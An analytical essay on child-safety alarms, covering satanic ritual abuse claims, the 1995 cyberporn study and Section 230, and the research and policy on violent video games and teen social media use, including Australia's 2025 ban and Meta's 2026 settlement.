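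The researchers also asked children aged 3 to 16 what they knew about the devil. Some of the youngest knew that the devil kills people, but none of the children knew of satanic sexual abuse. A child can pick up the missing parts from an adult's questions, and the Garven experiments show how quickly that can happen. An allegation of such abuse could therefore be false even if, as believers could argue, a child can't easily invent what they have never heard of.

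La Fontaine (1994) estimated in *Extent and Nature of Organised and Ritual Abuse* that child protection workers in England and Wales dealt with about 242 cases of organized abuse a year, about 21 of them with ritual allegations. Waterhouse (1994) reported in *Satanic abuse dismissed as 'myth' by government inquiry* that La Fontaine studied 84 cases of alleged ritual abuse and found no evidence of satanic rites in any of them. In three cases, abusers had used some kind of ritual, but their main purpose was sex. According to The Independent, those rituals looked nothing like the ones alleged in the other 81 cases. La Fontaine said that young children had supplied only fragments, which adults assembled into a story.

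### Day care compared with home

The day-care alarm was out of proportion to the evidence for cults. Judging whether it distorted priorities also requires knowing where children were being sexually abused. *Sexual Abuse in Day Care* (Finkelhor, Williams and colleagues, 1988) looked for every case that at least one investigating agency had substantiated between 1983 and 1985, and found cases at 270 facilities involving 1,639 children. Using the states with the best records, it estimated that 823 children a year were sexually abused in day-care centers, out of 1.5 million enrolled, or 5.5 in every 10,000. For children under six in their own households, the estimate was 19,000 out of 21.3 million, or 8.9 in every 10,000.

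The rates are rough. *David Finkelhor*, a page on the Little Rascals Day Care Case website, which defends the Edenton defendants, objects that one agency's finding is a weak test of whether abuse took place. If false cases were counted, the true day-care rate was even lower. But children spend much more time at home. For a child in day care 40 hours a week, the figures imply that the risk per hour was about twice as high there as at home, so they don't show that day care was safer. The totals are more useful for setting priorities, and they suggest that about 23 times as many young children were abused at home as in day care.

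David Finkelhor, who led the study, warned at the time against exaggerating the emphasis on day care, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abuse Threat Held Greater in the Home*. Lanning thought that Americans had learned in the 1970s that most abusers are relatives or acquaintances, but then slipped back into the more comfortable belief that the danger came from strangers, first kidnappers and then satanists. La Fontaine wrote that concern with satanic abuse diverted attention from the serious condition of the children involved.

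The best evidence for crowding out comes from individual investigations. Lanning describes a search in which police seized satanic objects and left behind other evidence that would have supported the victims' statements. He was angry that some molesters escaped because nobody could prove they belonged to a murderous cult. The effect on whole agencies is less clear. In Utah, investigators spent thousands of hours over two years on more than 125 alleged ritual crimes, according to an official report quoted in FAIR's *Ritual child abuse accusations in the 1990s*. But one full-time officer works about 2,000 hours a year, so a few people may have done all of this work. Nobody has produced figures showing that police or social workers dropped incest cases to hunt for cults.

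The Goodman studies suggest that the cult stories obscured another danger. The researchers had also asked about other kinds of religious abuse, mostly for comparison, and often found convincing evidence of it. Parents had beaten children to drive out the devil or refused them medical care. In 177 cases, the alleged abuser was a priest, minister or other religious professional, and nearly all of these cases involved sexual abuse. Such abuse became a national scandal only in 2002, through the Boston Globe's reports on Catholic priests.

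### The case against calling it a panic

Some scholars think the skeptics went too far. The political scientist Ross Cheit, after years of studying the trial records, argued in *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (2014) that many of the famous cases had begun with credible evidence. He thinks people who now remember only the wild claims are too quick to distrust children. Wood and several co-authors have disputed his reading of the records. Nine of the 11 McMartin jurors who spoke at a press conference after the first trial said they believed that someone had molested the children, although the prosecution hadn't proved who.

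Jurors can be wrong about that too, and the clinic's interviews may have shaped the children's testimony. The cases that got little publicity are better evidence. In the Finkelhor study, 83 percent of cases involved a single abuser and half involved a single known victim. Two-thirds included abuse in a bathroom, and in 62 percent at least one child had a physical injury. Someone who associates day-care abuse with false stories about tunnels could easily dismiss a child who reports abuse like this.

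An accusation with strange details can still be true. A southern district attorney told the Goodman team about five children who refused to visit their grandparents. The grandparents had black robes, candles and an inverted crucifix, and the children had chlamydia in their throats. Gail Goodman, who led the surveys, warned that extreme and unsupported claims made it harder for such victims to be heard. Lanning believed that most people who alleged ritual abuse had suffered some abuse or trauma, and told investigators to find out which parts of a story they could confirm.

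Very few of the people who raised false alarms seem to have been lying. A review of 47 studies in a bibliography from NCAC, an American center that trains child abuse professionals, concludes that deliberate false allegations seem to be rare. Most claims that investigators can't substantiate come from people with genuine but mistaken concerns.

### Better interviews

The day-care cases pushed psychologists to work out how to question young children without suggesting answers. Michael Lamb and colleagues at the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development wrote an interview protocol and tested it with police and social workers. The interviewer first tells the child that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and lets the child practice by describing a neutral event. The interviewer then asks the child to tell everything that happened, follows up using the child's own words, and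 leaves any necessary yes-or-no questions until the end. British officials issued their own guidance in 1992, and *Interviewing Child Witnesses under the Memorandum of Good Practice* (Davies and Westcott, 1999) reviewed the research on it for the Home Office.

According to *When Interviewing Children* (Saywitz, Lyon and Goodman, 2017), experts are close to consensus on the basic strategies after 30 years of such work. Interviewers can use these strategies just as well with a child whose father is the suspect as with a child from a day-care center, so the alarm over day-care abuse, the rarer danger, led to methods that also help investigate abuse within the family, the more common one. Wood expected that managers could get rid of the McMartin techniques fairly easily. He was less hopeful about clumsy interviewing, such as asking so many narrow questions that a child with something to report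 never gets the chance.

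## The 1995 alarm over internet pornography and the law it produced

In the summer of 1995, the weak evidence came from one article about pornography on computer networks, rather than from hundreds of interviews as in the day-care cases. Critics took about two weeks to show that a senator had misstated what the article's most famous figure meant. By then the Senate had voted to ban indecent material online. Congress enacted the ban in 1996, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1997. The same act contained an alternative by two congressmen, now known as Section 230, which still largely determines when Americans can sue a website over what its users post.

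### What Marty Rimm counted

Rimm was an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. His article, *Marketing Pornography on the Information Superhighway*, came out in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, which law students edit. The article combined two largely unrelated sets of data.

Most of the data came from adult bulletin boards, private computers that customers dialed by modem and paid to use. Rimm collected 917,410 short descriptions of files from 101 of these boards. Most of the boards he discussed did not give customers internet access at the time. About half asked his team for a copy of a driver's license before letting them in.

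The rest came from Usenet, a system of more than 14,000 public discussion groups that ran partly over the internet. Usenet carried mostly text. To post a picture, people had to convert it into text characters for readers to decode, so most pictures ended up in a few groups meant for them. Rimm checked those groups, added some sex groups from elsewhere on Usenet, and classed 83.5 percent of the pictures as pornographic. He seems not to have added ordinary pictures from other groups, which would have lowered the figure.

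So the 83.5 percent was a share of the pictures in the parts of Usenet where people posted pictures. A claim about the internet needs a much larger denominator, and Rimm's article supplied the numbers for one. About 3 percent of Usenet messages were in groups with pornographic pictures, and Usenet made up 11.5 percent of internet traffic:

0.03 × 0.115 = 0.00345, or about a third of 1 percent.

Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, two researchers at Vanderbilt University, likewise put explicit material on Usenet at less than half of 1 percent of all traffic, according to EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that opposed the ban. Rimm objected that pictures are much bigger files than text messages. He had a point, because the calculation multiplies a share of messages by a share of traffic. Measured by the amount of data, the same groups made up 22 percent of Usenet:

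0.22 × 0.115 = 0.0253, or about 2.5 percent.

Even this figure, the most favorable to Rimm, is about a thirtieth of 83.5 percent. Neither calculation covers the World Wide Web, which carried about a quarter of internet traffic by April 1995 and which Rimm had only begun to survey. He admitted in the article that nobody had reliable data on what share of internet traffic was pornography.

### From the magazine to the Senate floor

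*Time* got exclusive early access and made the article its cover story. The story gave the 917,410 items in one sentence and the 83.5 percent in the next, with only a mention of Usenet to suggest that the numbers came from different places. On 26 June, the day the issue appeared, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate that "83.5 percent of all computerized photographs available on the Internet are pornographic," according to the Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995). He said researchers had reviewed 900,000 images to reach that figure. Anyone who read the *Time* story closely could have seen that this was wrong, because the story described all 917,410 items as sexually explicit.

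The story also printed the 3 percent and the 11.5 percent. EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* and a July column on the website Wordyard (1995) complained that *Time* never multiplied them. Hoffman had warned the magazine's writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, about Rimm's methods before publication. In the Associated Press' *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995), Elmer-DeWitt said he had cut a sentence distinguishing the bulletin boards from the internet because it was clunky and the story was 50 lines too long. Twenty years later, in *Finding Marty Rimm* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015), he called it by far the worst story of his career. He recalled that he had sensed the problem while writing but was afraid of losing the cover.

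Hoffman and Novak posted their critique on the web, and the Associated Press was reporting on the dispute by 9 July. According to the R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power*, Mike Godwin, a lawyer at EFF, compared the study to surveying adult bookstores in Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble. Rimm lost his place on the witness list for a Senate hearing (Lapham, 1995, *The Internet's Army Ants Attack Time*), and Carnegie Mellon opened an inquiry. Critics could check Rimm's figure almost at once because he had published the numbers they needed, whereas Wertham had not published his case notes on comic books.

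Parents still had some reason to worry. *Time* described a ten-year-old who received pornographic pictures by email from a stranger, and the head of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children knew of 10 or 12 prominent cases of children being lured online in the past year. Those numbers are small for a country the size of the United States, but the problem grew as more children went online. In a national survey that David Finkelhor led in 1999 and 2000, a quarter of regular internet users aged 10 to 17 said that in the past year they had come across sexual pictures they didn't want to see.

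### What the article can and cannot have caused

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May 1995 | A New York court rules against the online service Prodigy over a user's post |
| 14 June 1995 | The Senate votes 84 to 16 for Senator James Exon's indecency amendment |
| 26 June 1995 | *Time*'s cover story appears, and Grassley cites it in the Senate |
| Early July 1995 | Hoffman and Novak publish their critique |
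| August 1995 | The House votes 420 to 4 for the alternative by Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden |
| February 1996 | President Clinton signs both measures into law |
| June 1997 | The Supreme Court strikes down the indecency provisions |

*From the Senate floor* (Thaler, 1995) confirms that the Senate voted 12 days before the cover story, so the story can't have influenced that vote. Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, persuaded his colleagues with a "blue book," a folder of pornographic pictures that a friend had downloaded for him. He invited senators to look through it at his desk. The debate was on live television, and few senators wanted to appear to vote for pornography. Weeks earlier, the chairman of the responsible committee had planned to set the amendment aside.

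Rimm might have had some influence before his research was published. Elmer-DeWitt wrote in 2015 that Exon had looked inside a folder of Rimm's findings, but his 1995 story, which quotes Exon on where the pictures came from, doesn't mention the folder. The earlier account is probably more reliable. Godwin claimed that anti-pornography campaigners had worked with Rimm, but he was fighting the law at the time and had inferred the connection from small clues. The evidence of an effect is better at Carnegie Mellon, where administrators moved in late 1994 to cut off more than 80 sex newsgroups, a decision Godwin linked to Rimm's research.

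The article could have helped the ban after June by keeping pornography in the news while the House considered the measure. But about six weeks after the *Time* cover, the House voted almost unanimously for the Cox-Wyden alternative. Time's *Online Erotica* reported a poll in which 42 percent wanted federal control of sexual content on computer networks and 48 percent opposed it. By Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria, there was plenty of concern but no consensus outside the Senate.

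The ban survived the final negotiations because senators had already voted for it publicly, not because of Rimm. Cox, a California Republican, writes that 84 of them had done so on television and couldn't easily explain a change of mind, so the negotiators kept both measures (Cox 2020).

### Why the indecency provisions failed

The Communications Decency Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send "indecent" material to a person under 18 or display "patently offensive" sexual material online where minors could see it. Defendants could avoid conviction by showing that they had made a good-faith effort to keep minors out, or had required a credit card or an adult access code.

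American law already banned obscenity, a narrow category that the Constitution doesn't protect even for adults. Indecency is much broader, and adults have a right to read and publish it. Someone who posted to a public newsgroup in 1996 couldn't know whether a 15-year-old was reading, so the safe course was to post only what was suitable for a 15-year-old.

In *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court accepted that the government may protect children from harmful material. But it held that this law suppressed too much speech between adults, that its key terms were vague, and that software for parents could provide much of the same protection while restricting less speech. It worried that the law might cover discussions of safe sex or prison rape. Two justices would have kept the ban for messages whose sender knew that every recipient was a minor. The ban on obscene material stayed in force.

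The Court also quoted Senator Patrick Leahy's complaint that the Senate had never held a hearing on the ban. Leahy had proposed studying the problem before legislating. During the final negotiations in December 1995, House members also considered replacing "indecent" with "harmful to minors," a narrower standard that the Court had accepted for shops in 1968. They kept "indecent" by 17 votes to 16.

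### How Section 230 outlived the ban

The ruling against Prodigy in May 1995 concerned an anonymous post that accused a brokerage firm of fraud. The court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it had rules about what users could post and tried to enforce them. In a similar case in 1991, another court had found that CompuServe, which didn't screen what appeared on its service, was not liable. A company that deleted pornography to protect children could therefore be liable for everything it failed to delete.

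Cox and Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote their amendment to remove that risk. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects services that remove material they consider objectionable. Cox and Wyden hoped that companies would voluntarily filter their services and offer parents tools to block unwanted material at home. Nobody had challenged Section 230 in *Reno*, so it stayed in force when the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions.

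Courts soon read Section 230 very broadly. In 1997, a federal appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that the company was not liable for false posts linking a man to the Oklahoma City bombing, even though he had told the company about them. A company could now leave up a post it knew was harmful and usually face no lawsuit. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws. According to Cox, it made possible sites built on users' reviews, videos and posts, since no company could check billions of messages in advance.

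Section 230's protection sometimes worked against the children the law was supposed to help. In 2016 an appeals court dismissed claims against the advertising site Backpage by women who said traffickers had sold them through its ads when they were minors. Congress passed an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. Cox blames the dismissal on how the plaintiffs' lawyers argued the case, because Section 230 doesn't protect a site that helps create illegal content. He is defending his own law, but its text does say this, and later plaintiffs got further by alleging that Backpage had rewritten ads.

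### Age checks from 1996 to 2025

The court in Philadelphia that first blocked the Communications Decency Act found that there was no effective way to establish people's ages online. Exon replied that the internet was a new medium and people could change how it worked. He was wrong about 1996, when the main proof of age available was a credit card and many sites charged nothing, but his prediction was reasonable.

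Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only material on commercial websites that was harmful to minors. Sites could avoid liability by checking visitors' ages. Lower courts blocked this law too, and the Supreme Court upheld the block five to four in 2004, largely because filters on home computers might protect children just as well without making adults identify themselves.

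The alarm of 1995 partly repeated itself in 2006, when parents, television programs and state attorneys general treated the social network MySpace as a place where child molesters looked for victims. The House voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries that received certain federal funds restrict access to social networks, but the Senate never passed the bill. A 2008 agreement between MySpace and 49 attorneys general set up a task force, led by Harvard's Berkman Center, to study age checks and other technology. The task force reported that bullying by other young people was a more common danger than adult predators, that many sexual approaches to minors came from other minors or young adults, and that no single technology would solve these problems. Several attorneys general rejected the findings, saying they relied on old data.

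By 2025 age checks had become much easier, and a phone gave a child access to far more pornography than Exon's blue book had. A 2023 Texas law required websites to verify their visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep such material from minors and may therefore require proof of age, and that the burden on adults was only incidental. On that reasoning, the Court applied a more lenient test than it had in *Reno*. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the Court should have kept the stricter test, although she thought the law might have passed it.

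The Texas law used almost the same standard that House negotiators had rejected by one vote in 1995. The decision doesn't settle how far states can go in requiring age checks for chatbots, because most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for a child to read.

### What was worth watching in 1995

The two measures were part of the first major overhaul of American telecommunications law in more than 60 years. Cox recalls that pornography got the public's attention but the negotiators worked mostly on the rest of the act. This is one participant's memory, but it suggests the alarm took little attention away from other work on the bill.

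The Cox-Wyden amendment, a general measure that reduced companies' responsibilities, was probably the most important text for a legislator who cared about long-term effects. No representative spoke against it. Nobody could have foreseen social networks with billions of users, but the two New York cases had already raised the question of what a service should do once it knows about a harmful post. In 1998 Congress answered that question for copyright by protecting online services from lawsuits if they remove infringing material after a complaint. It could have attached a similar condition to Section 230, or set a date for reviewing it. A duty to remove posts after complaints would have had a drawback too, since a cautious company might delete anything that anyone complained about.

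Privacy also deserved attention. The *Time* story reported that bulletin board operators were building databases of their customers' sexual tastes and adjusting what they sold to match, a small example of a practice that later became central to the internet economy. Congress addressed part of this problem in 1998 by requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. That requirement passed in the same spending bill as the Child Online Protection Act, so the continuing alarm over pornography did not stop Congress from acting on children's privacy.

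## The long dispute over video games, social media and young people

Critics discredited Marty Rimm's figure for internet pornography within weeks. But psychologists have argued about violent video games for more than 30 years and about social media for over a decade, and they still disagree about how much harm either does. Governments have acted while the dispute continues. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social networks. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay American states up to $17.1 billion.

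### Why the research keeps starting over

In 1941 an American pediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies, and compared them to alcoholics. Hardly anyone worries about radio now. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argues that concern about each new technology follows much the same course, in four stages.

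A panic begins when a technology takes up a growing share of children's free time. Adults assume it affects every child in the same way, and they blame it for whatever already worries them about young people, such as delinquency in the 1950s or depression now. Politicians then take up the cause because it lets them defend children against an unpopular industry. One of Orben's examples is Estes Kefauver, who investigated comic books in 1954. But politicians rarely know what to do, so they turn to scientists and fund research.

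Orben calls the next stage reinventing the wheel. Researchers have no general theory of how media affect children, so they can't use what they learned about television to predict the effects of smartphones. They start by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Some years later they find that the answer depends on the child and on what the child watches or plays. Later still they consider that unhappy children may spend more time on it. By then a newer technology has usually arrived. The public loses interest in the old one, and researchers start again with the same crude question about the new one.

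Orben predicts that good evidence will come too late to guide policy, and that an alarm will end because something newer comes along, not because researchers have answered the question. Both predictions are easy to check. However, the cycle can't show whether any particular alarm is mistaken. Many of the fears Orben describes now seem funny, but radio's lack of obvious harm to children is weak evidence that Instagram is harmless. Orben accepts this, and writes that somebody will invent a harmful technology sooner or later.

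### Violent video games

Two Senate committees held hearings on video games in December 1993 and March 1994. The games that upset senators most were *Mortal Kombat*, in which the winner of a fight could tear off the loser's head, and *Night Trap*, which used filmed actors. Nintendo had removed the blood from its version of *Mortal Kombat* but its rival Sega had not, and the two companies attacked each other at the hearings. Senator Joseph Lieberman threatened legislation if the industry didn't rate its games. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in September 1994, and Congress passed no law. The board mainly told parents what was in a game, unlike the code that comic book publishers had adopted under pressure, which restricted content.

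Psychologists wanted to know whether video games made players violent. They could not let students hurt each other, so they measured substitutes for violence. In a typical experiment, students briefly played a violent or nonviolent game and then competed with an opponent, who often didn't exist, to press a button first. The winner could blast the loser with noise, and researchers treated a louder or longer blast as aggression. In other experiments, they recorded how much hot sauce a player served to someone who disliked spicy food, or whether players completed "explo_e" as "explode" or "explore."

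Players of the violent game often scored as more aggressive. But blasting someone with noise is very different from assaulting them, and violent games also tend to be faster and more competitive than the games researchers compared them with. The psychologist Malte Elson also found more than 150 ways of scoring the blasts in about 130 publications that used the noise test. If a researcher can choose among 20 unrelated scores, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent significance threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Scores from the same experiment overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5 percent.

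This weakness mattered in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a 2005 California law banning the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the studies showed at best a correlation, and that a researcher on whom the state relied had found similar effects from cartoons. Justice Stephen Breyer attached a long list of studies to his dissent and argued that judges should leave the question to legislators. Contrary to Orben's prediction, research on video games did come in time to affect policy, but only because the Constitution put the burden of proof on the state.

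Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, committed to a plan of analysis in advance so that they could not choose among results. They interviewed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 about the games they had been playing and used official ratings to judge how violent those games were. They asked an equal number of parents and other carers how aggressively the teenagers had behaved in the past month. Teenagers who played more violent games were no more aggressive than the others.

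One month is a short time, and carers don't see everything. Anna Prescott and two colleagues pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people and reported in 2018 that players of violent games became slightly more physically aggressive. The standardized effect was about 0.08 after adjustment for earlier aggression and other differences between the children.

In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) called for less violence in video games marketed to children. About 230 scholars asked the APA in 2013 to stop making such statements because the evidence was too inconsistent. Two years later an APA task force reported a "consistent relation" between violent games and aggression but not enough evidence about crime, according to PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015). Other psychologists reanalyzed the task force's studies and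 found negligible effects on aggressive behavior.

Politicians and journalists kept citing the APA to explain mass shootings, so in 2020 it added that blaming games for violence was "not scientifically sound," according to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*. International Business Times' *Do Video Games Cause Violence?* notes that the APA still described a "small and reliable" link between games and aggressive outcomes. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024) argues that such statements confuse the public and that researchers should study violent games again.

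The APA's two claims are compatible. Violent games may make some players a little more likely to shout or push, but the evidence that they cause serious violence is poor. Arrests of American juveniles for violent crimes peaked in 1994 and fell by more than half over the next 20 years, while games became far more popular and realistic. Other causes of the decline could have hidden a small effect of games on crime, but they are unlikely to have hidden a large one.

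### What 0.4 percent means

In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being among more than 350,000 American and British teenagers surveyed. In some of the data, wearing glasses was more strongly associated with lower well-being than technology use was.

Researchers who use such surveys can choose among thousands of reasonable combinations of questions and statistical adjustments, so two honest teams can get opposite answers. Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis for a very large number of these combinations and reported the whole range of results.

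The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so 0.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Knowing how much time teenagers spend with technology therefore hardly helps predict which of them are unhappy. This does not mean that technology harms only 0.4 percent of teenagers, or that an effect of this size would be trivial. Suppose that 10 percent of teenagers with average use have low well-being, that well-being follows a bell curve, and that the correlation arises entirely because technology use lowers well-being. Then about 11 percent of teenagers whose use is one standard deviation above average would have low well-being, and about 12 percent of those at two standard deviations. A single family might never notice the difference, but among a few million heavy users it would mean tens of thousands more unhappy teenagers.

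The correlation may not be causal, though, since unhappy teenagers may go online more. The category "digital technology" also combines Instagram with television and homework, and an average can hide severe harm to a few children, such as those blackmailed by strangers. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that the correlation for girls and social media alone is more like 0.15 to 0.2. A correlation of that size accounts for 2 to 4 percent of the variation, five to ten times as much as Orben and Przybylski's figure, but it leaves most of the differences between girls unexplained and doesn't show which way the causation runs.

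### Haidt's case and the replies to it

Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the case to a wide audience in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who had an episode of major depression in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2010 to 29 percent in 2021. Haidt dates the change to the years when teenagers got smartphones and Instagram, and finds similar trends in other English-speaking countries. He argues that phones reduce teenagers' sleep, attention and time with friends, and he wants no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play.

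His most interesting argument is that an experiment that takes individuals off a platform could find no benefit even if everyone would be better off without it. A girl who quits Instagram alone, for example, may become lonelier because her friends are still there. If he is right, researchers need to test what happens when a whole age group quits at once.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in a *Nature* review of the book that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones. She added that in studies that follow teenagers over time, those who already have mental health problems often go on to use social media more. Odgers also warned that blaming social media might distract people from the real causes of the problem. The APA's president, Sandra Shullman, had made a similar argument in 2020 about video games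 and other predictors of violence. Both claims are plausible, but neither Odgers nor Shullman gave figures showing that money or staff had been diverted.

Newer evidence partly supports both sides. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues described an experiment with about 35,000 American adults before the 2020 election. People paid to leave Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations and seemed to come mainly from women under 25. These effects were small and were measured in adults, who left while most of their friends stayed.

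*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) uses yearly data from Australian adolescents. Those who spent more than two hours a day on social media had a higher risk of depressive symptoms a year later, and the extra risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13. This is progress by Orben's standards because the finding concerns a particular age group over a stated period. It is also better evidence for delaying social media use than for keeping 17-year-olds off it.

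For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 just before the country's ban. Those who had started using social media younger reported more anxiety and depression. Age at first use accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in anxiety, more than ten times Orben and Przybylski's figure for technology in general. However, the sample was small and fairly well off, and parents who allow early accounts may differ from other parents in ways that affect their children's anxiety.

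### Australia's ban after three months

The Australian law took effect on 10 December 2025. Ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, must take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts or face fines. The maximum fine was A$49.5 million until the government doubled it in June 2026. Children and parents face no penalties. The government's case included harms other than depression. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a medical journal editorial, reports that in a study the government commissioned, about 14 percent of children aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming behavior and more than half had experienced cyberbullying. Harms like these could justify a restriction even if the average effect on mood is tiny.

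eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by the Australian online safety regulator, compares answers from the same 803 children and their parents before the ban and about three months after it began.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
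| Children who said most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who said kids without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell less than account ownership, partly because children can use YouTube and some other platforms without logging in. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. They used messaging services and online video games more often than before.

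The ban hasn't yet tested Haidt's argument about groups, because most of the group is still on social media. About half of the children who kept accounts told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Fewer children now think their peers are all on social media, which is the kind of change Haidt hoped for, but the drop is small. eSafety says it is too early to judge whether the policy can work.

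An earlier result had looked much better. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reported that account ownership had dropped from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. Those figures probably came from the survey of 898 parents described in Howell's *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?* (2026). If so, part of the apparent drop may be accounts that children still use without their parents' knowledge.

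In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, independent researchers Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over. They also found no clear difference in daily use at the cutoff. But they designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points, so it could easily have missed one of 10 or 20. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, so the ban may have had some effect. BMJ Group, whose journal published the study, notes that most participants came from one state.

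Other governments acted before the effects of the ban were clear. Britain announced a similar restriction in June 2026, and the French National Assembly had passed one for children under 15. Australia is now investigating five companies, including Meta and TikTok, over their age checks, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*.

### Meta's settlement

American states turned to the courts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles over whether platforms deliberately addict children. In early August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. On 18 August another trial opened in Oakland, California, in a case that states had filed in 2023. Eight days later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, without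 admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The states could win this much without resolving the argument between Haidt and Odgers. The states accused Meta of misleading the public about its products' safety and of illegally collecting data from children under 13. Meta could be guilty of both even if Instagram causes only a small part of teenage depression.

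California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18. The main ones are:

- A limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- No notifications at night or during school hours.
- No counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- The option of a feed without personalized recommendations.
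- Age assurance to identify users under 18 and remove those under 13.

Under Meta's settlement with the states, an independent auditor will get access to the company's staff, internal documents and raw data. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, who thinks the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then be unlikely to see the data. The settlement also doesn't cover infinite scroll.

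Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years in any case. It will owe the other $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable restrictions and payments. Meta's time limit would then also fall to one hour. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. The company has an interest in saying so, but the Australian survey also found more children using Reddit and Pinterest after the ban. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, sees the deal as a way to constrain rivals. The full payment averages $1.7 billion a year, compared with Meta's annual revenue of around $200 billion.

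These measures are narrow, since the auditor checks only whether Meta does what it promised for teenagers. The money could have a wider effect, because states may spend it on after-school and summer programs and youth mental health services, which help children whose problems have nothing to do with a phone. If they do, the alarm over social media will have led to funding for some of the work that Odgers feared people would neglect.

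Legislators were still acting on concerns about social media in 2026, when teenagers already had AI chatbots. This counts against Orben's prediction that concern about one technology fades when a newer one arrives. Alvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation*, counts 77 bills and statutes, most of them from American states, that treat digital technology as a health risk. Lawsuits take years, so the institutional response to an alarm can peak after a newer worry has arrived. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to treat children.

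### Acting before the evidence is complete

Orben now puts more of the blame for slow research on companies. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue that technology firms leave safety research to outside scientists, deny them data and money, and then cite the lack of proof as a reason not to regulate. On this view, a government that waits for proof rewards companies that withhold the data and money needed to produce it. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias allege that some executives have refused to spend much on safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, which those executives also decline to fund.

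They propose public registries where people can report harms, as drivers report car crashes. They also want "minimum viable evidence," a lower threshold for governments and researchers to start testing remedies while still studying the harm. Expert panels or members of the public could set the threshold, and it would be lower still for a company that obstructs research or hides its own safety tests.

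The penalty for obstruction is the best part of the plan because it would give companies a reason to share data. Meta has promised to set up an independent research foundation and give it data, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That should help if the foundation's researchers can choose their own questions and publish their findings.

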